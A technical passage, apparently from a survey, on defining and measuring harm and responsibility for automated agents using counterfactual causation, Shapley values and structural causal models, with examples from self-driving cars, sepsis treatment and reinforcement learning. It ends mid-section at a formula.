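Even with a sensible baseline, comparing outcomes can lead to odd conclusions about harm. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car could alert its driver, Bob, but it is designed to give him ten seconds to react, and the collision is eight seconds away. The software instead steers into the safety fence, and the impact injures Bob, though much less than if the software had done nothing. His utility, a number for how well things turn out for him, is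 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle.

On a purely counterfactual account, an action harms someone if an alternative would have left that person better off. The manufacturer compares steering into the fence only with doing nothing, which would have been worse for Bob, so on that comparison the car did not harm him. But Bob insists that he could have swerved around the other vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car did harm him. The dispute is partly factual, because it depends on how quickly Bob would have reacted.

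The account has two other weaknesses that no list of facts would fix. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp and kills everyone in it, but rebels would otherwise have killed them all shortly afterwards. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, so on this account the drone did not harm them. The account also treats every failure to help as a harm. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, so on this account Batman has harmed him.

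To deal with these cases, Beckers and colleagues introduce a default utility, a threshold below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if:

1. the person's utility is below the default, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

Robin had no reason to expect the golf clubs, so the default is a life without them, and not getting them does not harm him. If he were a caddy whose employer had bought him clubs every season, the default could include the clubs, and withholding them would then be a harm. The causal structure is the same in both cases, but the default differs.

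For the word "caused", Beckers and colleagues use the definition that Halpern (2015) sets out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the original version in 2001. In the modified version, a set of events X is a cause of an outcome if:

1. the events in X and the outcome all happened,
2. the outcome would not have happened if the variables in X had taken other values while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept the values they actually had, and
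3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If the set of other variables is empty, the second condition is the but-for test that courts use, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Any event that passes this test is also a cause under the modified definition. Some events that fail it also count as causes when other variables are held fixed.

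In Bob's case, the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. If we hold that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence. Steering therefore caused his injury, and if the default is that he is unhurt, the car harmed him. But the harm is not strict, because in reality doing nothing would have led to a worse crash. If alerting Bob is included as an option, and he was right about his driving, the harm is strict. The drone's attack is also a strict harm, because the refugees' alternative fate was equally bad but not worse.

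Holding the facts fixed in this way produces a strange scenario in which the car hits neither the fence nor the vehicle directly in front of it. The verdict is defensible as a description of how Bob came to be hurt, but it would be a poor training signal. Doing nothing would also have harmed him, so an agent penalized equally for every harm would have no reason to prefer steering into the fence. Penalizing only strict harm would restore that preference when the only options are doing nothing and steering, because only doing nothing would be a strict harm.

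The default utility also makes disagreements explicit but does not settle them. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose software is more accurate than human doctors on average but misses a patient's operable brain tumour. The patient's family compares the death with the result of a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. The family and the hospital could agree on every causal fact and still choose different defaults.

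### Two errors and one failure

Another difficulty arises when several actions contribute to the same harm. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an agent makes two errors and its run fails. For instance, a vehicle might hit an obstacle after neither slowing down nor steering around it. If it had to do both to get past safely, either error alone was enough to cause the collision, so the collision was overdetermined. If slowing down or steering alone would have prevented the collision, it took both errors to cause it.

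The recorded run fits both models, but they disagree about what a correction would achieve:

| | Either error was enough | Both errors were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for failure | E₁ or E₂ | E₁ and E₂ |
| Recorded run, with both errors | Fails | Fails |
| Same run with one error corrected | Still fails | Succeeds |
| But-for test | Neither error is a cause | Each error is a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | The two errors together are the cause | Each error is a cause |
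| Shapley value | ½ for each error | ½ for each error |

When either of the vehicle's two serious errors was enough to cause the collision, the but-for test absurdly counts neither as a cause. It is still true, as the test implies, that correcting only one of them would not have prevented the collision.

Under the modified definition, no single error is a cause in that model either. If we correct E₁, we may hold E₂ only at its actual value, so the run still fails. Correcting both errors prevents the failure and correcting just one does not, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each error part of a cause. The original definition counts each error as a cause by itself, because it also allows us to suppose that the other error did not happen.

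When both errors were needed, each passes the but-for test and is therefore a cause under every version of the definition.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group, divides a failure into numerical shares. Let v(S) be 1 if the run fails when it contains only the errors in S, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of an error is the average difference it makes as we add the errors one at a time, over every possible order. For two errors:

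φ₁ = ½ [v({E₁}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({E₁, E₂}) − v({E₂})]

If either error was enough, this is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. If both were needed, it is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. The calculation for E₂ is the same.

The agreement follows from two rules that define the Shapley value. The shares must add up to the whole, and causes that play interchangeable roles must receive equal shares. Two interchangeable errors behind one failure therefore always get half each. Correcting only one of the errors achieves nothing in one model and prevents the failure entirely in the other, so a share of one half does not mean that the correction would halve the chance of failure.

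Equal shares can still be a sensible training signal, because an agent that learns to avoid both errors will succeed under either model. They are less useful to an engineer who has time to fix only one error. Diao and colleagues, who train language-model agents to use software tools, divide the penalty for a shared consequence equally among the steps responsible for it. They call this a "neutral convention", because a single run cannot show how much each decision contributed. Replaying the run with one error corrected could distinguish the models.

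### When one cause gets there first

In the two-error example, both errors play the same role, but in cases of pre-emption, one cause produces the harm before another can. Halpern uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it.

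The modified definition gives the intuitive answer if the model includes a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same test does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether he throws or not. But if the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, it is identical to the first model of the two errors, and the pair of throws is the cause. Shapley values computed from the throws would give each child one half, even though only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

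An accident record therefore needs enough detail to show how the harm came about. Suppose a vehicle brakes for an obstacle it would otherwise have hit, and a lorry runs into the back of it. The probability of necessity is zero, because a collision would have happened either way. Yet braking is a cause under the modified definition, because if we hold fixed that the vehicle did not hit the obstacle, there would have been no collision without braking. If the vehicle braked and still hit the obstacle, braking was not a cause under either test. These two cases look the same in a log that records only "collision".

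We could also change the but-for verdict by defining the harm event as a rear-end collision, which would not have happened without braking. But a narrow definition makes it easy to blame an action that replaced a serious harm with a lesser one of a different kind.

### Responsibility shared between agents

The same logical patterns appear when the two errors belong to different agents. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call an agent responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. In many American states, a prisoner on death row needs the support of both a board and the governor to receive clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed clemency. They call this a responsibility gap. In another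 case, fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Each factory could have saved the fish by itself, so both are responsible, which they call diffusion.

Under this definition, responsibility depends on whether someone could have prevented an outcome, regardless of whether they behaved badly. Naumov's uncle once braked for a yellow light, and the lorry behind him was too heavy to stop in time. In Jiang and Naumov's model of the accident, the uncle is responsible because driving on would have guaranteed no collision. The lorry driver is not responsible because by then he could not prevent it. A court would probably also consider why the lorry was following so closely.

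Shapley values can avoid both gaps and double counting when outcomes are uncertain. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two vehicles approaching a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one stops. Braking fails to stop vehicle 1 with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. In the case Mu and Najib analyse, neither vehicle brakes, so they crash.

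To calculate the shares, Mu and Najib keep the actual choice of some vehicles and let the others do whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking:

| Vehicles that keep their actual choice not to brake | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Vehicle 1's share is ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and vehicle 2's is ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These add up to 0.88, all of the avoidable risk. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow. If we instead measured how much each vehicle would have reduced the risk by braking alone, the contrasts would be 0.8 and 0.4. These add up to 1.2, which is more than the probability of the crash.

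The shares again depend on a comparison, here with the best action each vehicle could have taken. Vehicle 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. If vehicle 2 had perfect brakes and still didn't use them, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6, while vehicle 1's would fall to 0.4. Mu and Najib find it reasonable to expect more from a more capable agent. Qi and colleagues are more critical of using Shapley values to assign blame, because agents who contribute more to a joint task can get more of it, which may not match ordinary ideas of responsibility.

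### Harm that passes through other agents' reactions

An action can also cause harm by changing what other agents do later. A vehicle's braking, for example, might cause harm only because the driver behind swerves into another lane. To say how much of the harm resulted from the driver's reaction, we need to separate that reaction from the other effects of braking.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the system recommended treatment C and the patient did badly. A counterfactual calculation might show that recommending treatment E would probably have led to a better outcome. But E may be no better than C for the patient. The outcome might have improved only because E was such an odd recommendation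 that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen another treatment.

Their agent-specific effect isolates the clinician's part by using three versions of the same case:

1. In the first, the system recommends E, and everyone reacts as they naturally would. We note what the clinician does.
2. The second is the case as it happened, with recommendation C.
3. In the third, the system recommends C and takes all its later actual actions, but the clinician behaves as in the first version.

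The effect through the clinician is the expected outcome in the third version minus the actual outcome. All three versions use the same noise, inferred from the recorded case.

An older method, path-specific effects, switches off some of the arrows in the causal graph. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this can miss part of the reaction. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient's condition becomes critical. The obvious path-specific calculation blocks the effect of E on the patient, so the clinician sees the same condition as before and the calculated effect is always zero. In the three-version calculation, E can change the patient's condition in the first version, and the clinician's response to that change carries over to the third.

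Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go on to divide the whole effect of an action. Let Y be the actual outcome, Y_both the outcome if the action had been different and everything had followed from that, and Y_agents the outcome if only the agents' later actions had changed accordingly. Then:

E[Y_both] − Y = (E[Y_agents] − Y) + (E[Y_both] − E[Y_agents])

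The first bracket on the right is the effect through the agents' later actions. The second is what the change in the environment adds once the agents have changed. The two parts always add up to the total. They generally would not if we measured the environment's effect with the agents' actions held at their recorded values, for the same reason that the two vehicles' separate contrasts came to 1.2.

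The split depends on changing the agents first. We could equally well change the environment first and then count what the agents add, and if the two interact, the shares would differ.

Shapley values then divide the first part among the agents. In a simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the system's advice to use mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. With vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the model gives an 82% chance of success. That effect divides as follows:

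| Route from the different treatment to the outcome | Share of the effect | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the patient's condition | 54.4% | 0.446 |
| The AI system's later recommendations | 26.5% | 0.217 |
| The clinician's own later decisions | 19.1% | 0.157 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond to the change. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision, which excludes the share that passed through the system.

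They also tested the method on 600 failed treatments in the simulator, selecting 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The separate effects through the clinician and the system often failed to add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up, but only because they are defined to. The change in the clinician's share is more informative. It fell as the simulated clinician trusted the system more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it, as it should under a sensible measure. Because the selected actions all had very large effects, the shares may not be typical.

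In a further experiment, two simulated robots delivered objects on instructions from a language model, the planner. The researchers made one robot disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner's Shapley share was zero even though it changed its instructions. Only the robots could move anything, so the whole effect through agents went to the robot that disobeyed. This is a limitation, because a supervisor who influences events only by giving instructions could escape attribution in the same way. The problem doesn't arise for the AI system in the sepsis simulator, because its recommendation takes effect unless the clinician overrides it.

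All these figures also depend on noise monotonicity, an assumption about noise that Triantafyllou and colleagues use to make the counterfactual outcomes identifiable. Any decision process of this kind can be written as an SCM that satisfies the assumption, so data on actions and outcomes cannot refute it. For yes-or-no variables, it implies ordinary monotonicity, the assumption under which braking for an obstacle never causes a collision. The 82% in the sepsis case and every share of it therefore depend on the model as well as the data. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that bounds on the counterfactual probabilities could replace the single figures, but the shares might not then add up to the total.

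## Training a model on labels from a structural causal model

A recorded drive has only one outcome, so we can't tell from the record alone whether braking changed it. In a structural causal model (SCM), we can run the same drive twice with the same noise but a different action. We can then compare the two outcomes to compute a contribution label, a training target for whether, or how far, the action contributed to a harm. A network trained on many of these labels can label new drives without the SCM. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* that this kind of training is possible only with synthetic data.

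### From noise to labels

For the braking vehicle, the procedure is:

1. Draw values for the noise terms N_U, N_A and N_Y.
2. Compute the obstacle status U and the logging policy's action A.
3. Impose braking and compute the outcome Y(1).
4. Impose not braking, with the same U and N_Y, and compute Y(0).
5. Compute a label from the two outcomes.
6. Save as inputs only what a deployed system would have, such as camera images and the action. Add the outcome if the network will judge accidents after they happen.
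7. Repeat for many drives, and train a network to predict the label from the inputs.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong by including N_Y among the network's inputs. The network could then reproduce every label, but it would be useless on a real road, where no sensor measures N_Y.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *CAFE* with thousands of different SCMs. They generate random causal graphs and equations, then compute each variable after its causes, applying the same equation and noise to the factual and counterfactual values of those causes. The network receives a table of other individuals' records, one individual's complete record (including the outcome), and an alternative action. It predicts that individual's outcome under the alternative action. The individual's record can include effects of the original action, such as a patient's cholesterol level while taking a statin.

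Whether the labels are counterfactual or interventional depends on what stays fixed between the two runs. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) describes software that controls this with a single setting. Keeping the sampled noise gives counterfactual labels, and keeping only the causes of the action gives interventional ones. In the braking example, the interventional setting would keep the obstacle and draw a new N_Y.

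### Three possible targets

An engineer could train the network on any of three labels:

- The harm label is 1 if the drive ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. It needs no SCM.
- The contrast label is Y(1) − Y(0). It is +1 if braking caused a collision, −1 if braking prevented one, and 0 if braking made no difference.
- The necessity label applies only to drives on which the vehicle braked and collided. It is 1 if the vehicle would not have collided without braking, and 0 otherwise.

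The averages of these labels for braking are:

| Label | Question | Obstacle ahead | Clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Did a collision occur? | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | Did braking make a collision more probable? | −0.4 | +0.03 |
| Necessity | Would this collision not have happened otherwise? | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 |

Braking for an obstacle looks dangerous under the harm label but protective under the contrast label. The necessity label has a range because its average depends on the noise assumption, while the contrast label's average does not.

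The necessity label also shares the but-for test's weakness. If a vehicle made two errors and either was enough to cause the collision, each error gets a label of 0. An engineer could instead compute labels from Halpern's modified definition of a cause, but this takes a large search because the program must check, for every candidate cause, which other facts could be held fixed.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, carry out this search for the predictions of neural networks. Their algorithm rules out whole groups of combinations at once, and with a limit of 180 seconds per case it handled SCMs of up to 28 yes-or-no variables, which have about 23 trillion combinations. In 69% of their cases there was more than one minimal cause, so there was no single answer to use as a label. In a case study on a US food-assistance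 programme, treating the inputs as independent instead of using the SCM more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the causes reported this way were spurious according to the SCM.

### Why the network learns the average label

Two drives can look identical to the network and still have different labels, because their noise differs. Suppose the network outputs g for input x, and L is the label. The expected squared loss is:

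E[(L − g)² | x] = Var(L | x) + (E[L | x] − g)²

The network cannot change the variance, so the loss is smallest when its output g equals the average label for that input. The same average minimizes cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels. With enough data and capacity, a network trained on necessity labels therefore outputs the SCM's probability of necessity given its input.

This passes the SCM's noise assumption on to the network. The shared-danger and opposed-dangers rules give every action the same collision probabilities, and so does a model with separate noise for each action. For a collision after braking, they would train the network to give very different answers:

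| Noise in the collision equation | Obstacle recorded | Clear road recorded | Obstacle status not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Separate noise for each action | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Opposed dangers | 0.50 | 1 | 0.53 |

The usual check on held-out data would not expose the problem, because each network would be well calibrated on new labels from its own SCM. A larger network or more simulated drives would only bring its estimate closer to 3%, 24% or 53%.

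One argument for the middle row comes from *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026), which studies models in which an outcome remains a matter of chance even when all its causes are fixed. If such a model includes every cause, the result under one action carries no information about the result under another, so separate noise is correct. But a collision model that leaves out wet roads and tired drivers doesn't meet that condition. Watson and Beckers prove that when there may be a hidden common cause, their models allow exactly the same range of answers as ordinary SCMs, unless we add further assumptions.

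One such assumption is that no hidden condition makes the outcome nearly certain. Suppose that with an obstacle ahead, the collision probability is between 10% and 90% in every hidden condition, whether or not the vehicle brakes. Watson and Beckers' method then narrows the range for the probability of necessity for a collision after braking from 0–50% to 12.5–32.5%. Data can refute such an assumption but not confirm it. For example, only 2% of drives without braking on clear roads end in a collision, so the collision probability there can't be at least 10% in every hidden condition.

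Han and colleagues get a single answer by assuming additive noise. If an equation predicts a stopping distance of 30 metres and the vehicle took 34, the noise was 4 metres, and the prediction for any other action is also 4 metres too short. This is a strong assumption, since it means a wet road adds the same distance to a gentle stop as to a hard one. It also does not work for collisions, because knowing that a collision happened only narrows N_Y to a range of values.

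Danisman and colleagues try to learn the dependence between the two outcomes. They observe that most earlier networks of this type trained on one outcome per simulated individual, and so treated the two outcomes as independent by default. Their networks train on both outcomes together, which improved the estimates and the stated uncertainty in most of their tests. Part of the gain is statistical, because much of the noise that the two outcomes share cancels in their difference, as it does in paired rollouts.

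They also argue that as more real data arrive, the network's answer more closely reflects the SCMs that fit those data. More data would not help with braking, because the shared-danger and opposed-dangers rules fit every possible set of records equally well. The network's answer would depend on how often each rule appeared among the training SCMs. Danisman and colleagues call setting the correlation between outcomes by hand a guess, but in a case like this, choosing the training SCMs is also a guess.

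### Using bounds as labels

An alternative is to train the network on Tian and Pearl's lower and upper bounds, which need no noise assumption. In a 2025 simulation, Wang and Li used the bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency as labels for the roughly 2,000 well-sampled groups. The groups were defined by 15 observed features, and five hidden features also confounded the action and the outcome. Wang and Li compared how well five types of model predicted the bounds from the observed features.

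A simple feed-forward network did best, with a mean error of 0.0225 for the lower bound and 0.0247 for the upper. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had errors of 0.092 and 0.124. Wang and Li could measure these errors because they knew the SCM and could calculate the true bounds for every group.

This shows that a network can estimate bounds for groups with few records when the groups follow a common pattern. They did in this SCM, because the features affected the action and the outcome only through two weighted sums. The hidden features were also independent of the observed ones. The study did not test whether the method would detect a rare combination of features that doesn't follow the pattern, such as worn tyres on ice. It used no real data, and a single synthetic SCM supplied both the training labels and the correct answers.

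*Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to four SCMs and far fewer records. The researchers also trained on broader groups, in which some features could take either value. With 200,000 records, the network's mean errors were between 0.02 and 0.04, against 0.15 to 0.19 from applying the formulas directly to each small group. For one simulated patient, the true bounds were 0.22 and 0.27. The few matching records gave 1.0 for both bounds, which would have led a doctor to prescribe a toxic drug, while the network predicted 0.20 and 0.29. The researchers acknowledge that true bounds are generally unavailable for real data, so such predictions are hard to check outside a simulation.

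### Why records alone do not supply the SCM

All of these methods start from an SCM that somebody has written down. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in general, a neural network cannot learn an SCM from the recorded drives instead, even if it is large enough to approximate almost any function.

Xia and colleagues define a neural causal model as an SCM whose equations are neural networks and whose noise terms are random numbers between 0 and 1. For any SCM whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it on all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Neural networks can therefore represent the right answer, but many other neural causal models match the same records and give different interventional effects. Xia and colleagues show that for almost all SCMs (all but a set of measure zero), matching the records does not guarantee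 the right interventional effects. Likewise, for almost all SCMs, matching the interventional effects does not guarantee the right counterfactuals.

Suppose the braking records contain only the action and the outcome. One model that fits them has a hidden obstacle and an interventional contrast of −0.056. Another has no obstacle. The vehicle brakes at random on 26% of drives, and braking itself raises the collision rate from 4.1% to 29.2%, a contrast of +0.251. Both models fit the records equally well, so training on them cannot distinguish the two models.

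An assumption about causal structure could separate them, but more data would not. Xia and colleagues build such assumptions into the network as a causal diagram of which variables may affect each other and which may share a hidden cause. Their algorithm checks whether the diagram and the data together determine the effect and, if so, estimates it. Schulte and Poupart's argument for online learning also relies on a structural assumption, that the learner observes everything that influences the action.

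*Do-PFN* (2025) trains a network on data from many random SCMs to predict the effects of interventions from observational records alone. The network still relies on structural assumptions, which come from the collection of SCMs used to train it. If the two models of the braking records were equally common in that collection, the best single prediction would be a contrast of about +0.10, which is wrong for both. If the model with the hidden obstacle were nine times as common, the prediction would be about −0.03. Han and colleagues' network outputs a distribution, so it could show both candidate answers, but the weight on each would still come from the training SCMs.

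### Reversing the logging policy

One way to find out whether a trained network has learned an association or an effect is to change how the logging policy behaves and leave the rest of the SCM alone. Suppose a second policy reverses the original one, braking for only 10% of obstacles but on 90% of clear roads:

| | Original logging policy | Reversed logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate after braking | 29.2% | 5.9% |
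| Collision rate after not braking | 4.1% | 56.0% |
| Association | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Interventional contrast | −0.056 | −0.056 |

The reversed policy brakes mostly on clear roads, so braking now appears very safe, although its effect has not changed. An engineer can train one network on each set of drives and compare their estimates. If the estimates change with the association between braking and harm, the networks have learned the logging policy's habits. The estimates must also match the known contrast, since networks that always output zero would agree with each other. An action with no effect, such as switching on hazard lights, is a useful second check because its correct contrast is zero in every state.

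A network can fail this test even if all its contrast labels are correct. Suppose its inputs include the logging policy's action but not the obstacle. Under the original policy, the average contrast label is −0.27 on drives with braking and +0.02 on the others, because the policy's decision to brake is evidence of an obstacle. Under the reversed policy, the two averages are swapped. An engineer can avoid this by adding the obstacle to the inputs or by choosing actions at random when generating the training drives. With random actions, the average label is −0.056 with or without braking.

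With necessity labels, the test should compare results separately for obstacles and clear roads. Under the reversed policy, most collisions after braking happen on clear roads, where braking is more likely to be the cause. The range for the probability of necessity across all these collisions therefore moves from 3–53% to 49–91%, even though no mechanism has changed. The range within each group stays the same. Even with separate comparisons, the test cannot distinguish the shared-danger rule from the opposed-dangers rule, because both give stable answers.

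### A 36-fold safety gain that disappeared

A badly designed test can make a model appear to have learned causal relationships when it has not. The first version of *Outcome-Aware Agents* reported that a planner using a causal forward model violated a safety condition in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for a planner using a transformer. The paper attributed this 36-fold improvement to the model's causal structure. Madapathi later reran the experiments, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

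The first fault was that the causal model had learned no causal links. The link strengths had started exactly at the threshold for counting as a link, and two penalties in the training loss pushed them below it, so each variable's prediction depended only on the action. The true graph for the 10-variable system had 8 links, so an empty graph has 8 errors. The original paper reported the same number of errors for the learned graph and presented it as a sign of precision.

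The second fault explains how such a model could do so well. Every candidate action in the test directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a model could pass by knowing only that setting a variable to some value gives it that value. It did not have to predict how the action would affect other variables.

The transformer did badly for a reason unrelated to causation. It was trained on action values between −1.5 and 1.5, but the unsafe values in the test were between 1.6 and 2.5. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Two other non-causal networks had no violations once the test used their predictions of the observed variables instead of their internal factors.

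A control without access to the current state would have scored almost perfectly, which would have shown that the test was weak. The replacement experiments tested mostly indirect effects, and the factored causal model's lead was much smaller in them.

### What paired counterfactual data added

In the first version, the causal model was also the only one trained on noise-free counterfactual states, so it was unclear whether its better results came from its architecture or the extra data. In the corrected study, Madapathi paired each training step with the result of a different random action under the same noise, and gave these pairs either to every model or to none.

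The causal models used the pairs by estimating the noise as the gap between the predicted and the actual next state. They then simulated the other action and added the same noise back. The table gives safety violations on the same normalised scale as before, from 0 for the oracle planner to 1 for the no-model planner:

| Model and graph size | Without paired data | With paired data |
|---|---|---|
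| Factored causal model, 10 variables | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factored causal model, 20 variables | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Recurrent network, 10 variables | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, 10 variables | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The pairs made no difference to the factored model on the smaller graphs, where it already recovered every link. They seem to have helped it on the larger graphs, but there were only two of those. The less structured models gained little or nothing. Madapathi suggests that a model that estimates the noise can use a pair to learn about the underlying mechanism, while for other models the pair only serves as one more example of an action and its result. If that is right, simply adding counterfactual outcomes to a harm predictor's training data may achieve little.

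*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar control. It trains two versions of every competing method, one with its usual loss and one with an added penalty for errors on the true counterfactual outcomes. Any remaining advantage must come from the model itself.

### From the simulator to the road

A network trained in a simulator can fail on the road because conditions there are different. Suppose its inputs don't show obstacles, and it has learned the average contrast of −0.056, which assumes obstacles on 20% of drives. In a district with obstacles on 5% of drives, the true average would be about +0.009, so braking on every drive would do slightly more harm than good. A network whose inputs include obstacles avoids this error because it learned separate contrasts of −0.4 with an obstacle and +0.03 without one.

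Even if the network observes the obstacle, its predictions will be wrong if the simulator models the mechanism incorrectly. For example, if worn brakes raise the collision probability after braking for an obstacle from 0.4 to 0.6, the true contrast is −0.2, but the network still predicts −0.4.

Training on a wide variety of SCMs offers some protection. Han and colleagues found that training only on simple structures, in which the action affects no recorded variable, could reduce accuracy on other structures. They also report strong results in realistic manufacturing and viticulture settings that go beyond the assumptions of their training SCMs.

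On six of seven standard synthetic data sets, their network had the lowest error of all the methods they trained, and on the seventh it came a close second. Its error was at most 0.15 on five of the seven. It did worst on the two data sets most like the braking problem, where its errors of 0.93 and 1.20 were only moderately better than the 1.36 and 1.37 from assuming that the action makes no difference. Both are named after Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when the data are split into groups, as it does for braking.

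Madapathi tested the factored model only on systems that matched its assumptions, so nobody yet knows whether its advantage would hold with unfamiliar mechanisms or hidden variables.

Engineers can check part of the transfer with a real experiment. On a test track with dummy obstacles, they could decide at random whether the vehicle brakes and compare the collision rates with the network's predicted contrasts. A mismatch would reveal a wrong mechanism, and a match would support the contrasts. The experiment can't test the necessity estimates, because the shared-danger and opposed-dangers rules predict the same collision rates on the track. Engineers could instead train a separate network under each plausible noise assumption and report how far the necessity estimates differ.

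## Penalising caused harm in policy learning

An ordinary cost penalises an agent for every harm event, including those it could not have prevented. Even with the best policy, which is to brake for obstacles and drive on when the road is clear, the braking vehicle collides on 9.6% of drives. If the limit is 5%, no policy can meet it, and the penalty multiplier keeps rising throughout training. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, warn that this destabilises learning. The penalty eventually becomes so large relative to the reward that progress on the task counts for almost nothing.

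Engineers often avoid the problem by starting every training run in a state from which harm is avoidable, for example with the vehicle at rest in the middle of its lane. The agent then gets little practice in dangerous states and may behave badly if another driver forces it into one.

Another remedy is to penalise only the harm the agent caused. This makes the limit achievable, because an agent that copies the comparison policy causes no harm relative to it. Subtracting the same unavoidable harm for every action doesn't change how the actions rank, but the ranking can change if the method still penalises an agent for bringing about a harm that would have happened anyway.

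### Blame for a forest fire

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) gives such a case. Albert can light his campfire at a safe site or at an unsafe one, which is easier to reach but where the campfire will set the forest alight. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down whichever site Albert chooses. The agent, playing Albert, receives a reward of 10 for the safe site or 20 for the unsafe one, and a penalty of 100 if the forest burns. It therefore totals −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, so an ordinary agent learns to start the fire.

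Herlau replaces the fixed loss of 100 with a penalty based on blame:

1. When the forest burns, list the actual causes of the fire, using a Halpern-Pearl definition and an SCM that the designer supplies.
2. For each cause, estimate how far the agent's actions hastened it.
3. Multiply the loss of 100 by the largest of these blame scores.

The blame for a cause is:

B = 1 − T(a) / T_max

T(a) is the expected number of steps until the cause occurs, given the agent's action, and T_max is the longest expected wait the agent could have achieved. An action that cuts the wait from 20 steps to 2 gets a blame of 0.9. The agent learns these waiting times from experience, using updates similar to those in Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values.

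T_max carries over from earlier steps, so behaving well after a catastrophic mistake does not remove the blame. T_max resets if the agent makes the situation safe again. In Herlau's example, a driver who is usually reckless has an accident on a day when he drives safely, and he should not be blamed for it.

The second step keeps the agent from being penalised for the pyromaniac's fire, even though that fire is also an actual cause. If Albert could have restrained the pyromaniac, letting him go would have shortened the wait, and Albert would bear some blame for that fire too.

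In the simulation, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of striking at each step. Herlau trained 50 agents with each method. The ordinary agents averaged −80.0, which means they burned the forest down, while the blame-based agents averaged −90.0 by camping safely. The estimated blame was 0.99 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac. When the agent's actions took effect only 70% of the time, the blame for the campfire fell to 0.74, but the agents still camped safely.

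This signal combines actual causation with an interventional estimate of how far the agent can delay an event. To use it, someone must write down the correct SCM and the rules that link the simulator's states to the SCM's variables. Herlau accepts that a designer could get the same behaviour by adjusting the rewards by hand, but argues that the adjustment should follow from a definition of cause.

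The experiment is an easy test of that definition. A run ends when the forest burns, so if the campfire comes first, the pyromaniac's fire is never recorded. The campfire then counts as a cause in the SCM even under the but-for test. The harder case, in which two fires are recorded and either alone would have burned the forest, rarely arises.

### Weighing harm more heavily than benefit

Richens and colleagues penalise counterfactual harm, the expected loss relative to what a default action would have brought about in the same case. Their agent maximises a harm-penalised utility:

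V = U − κh

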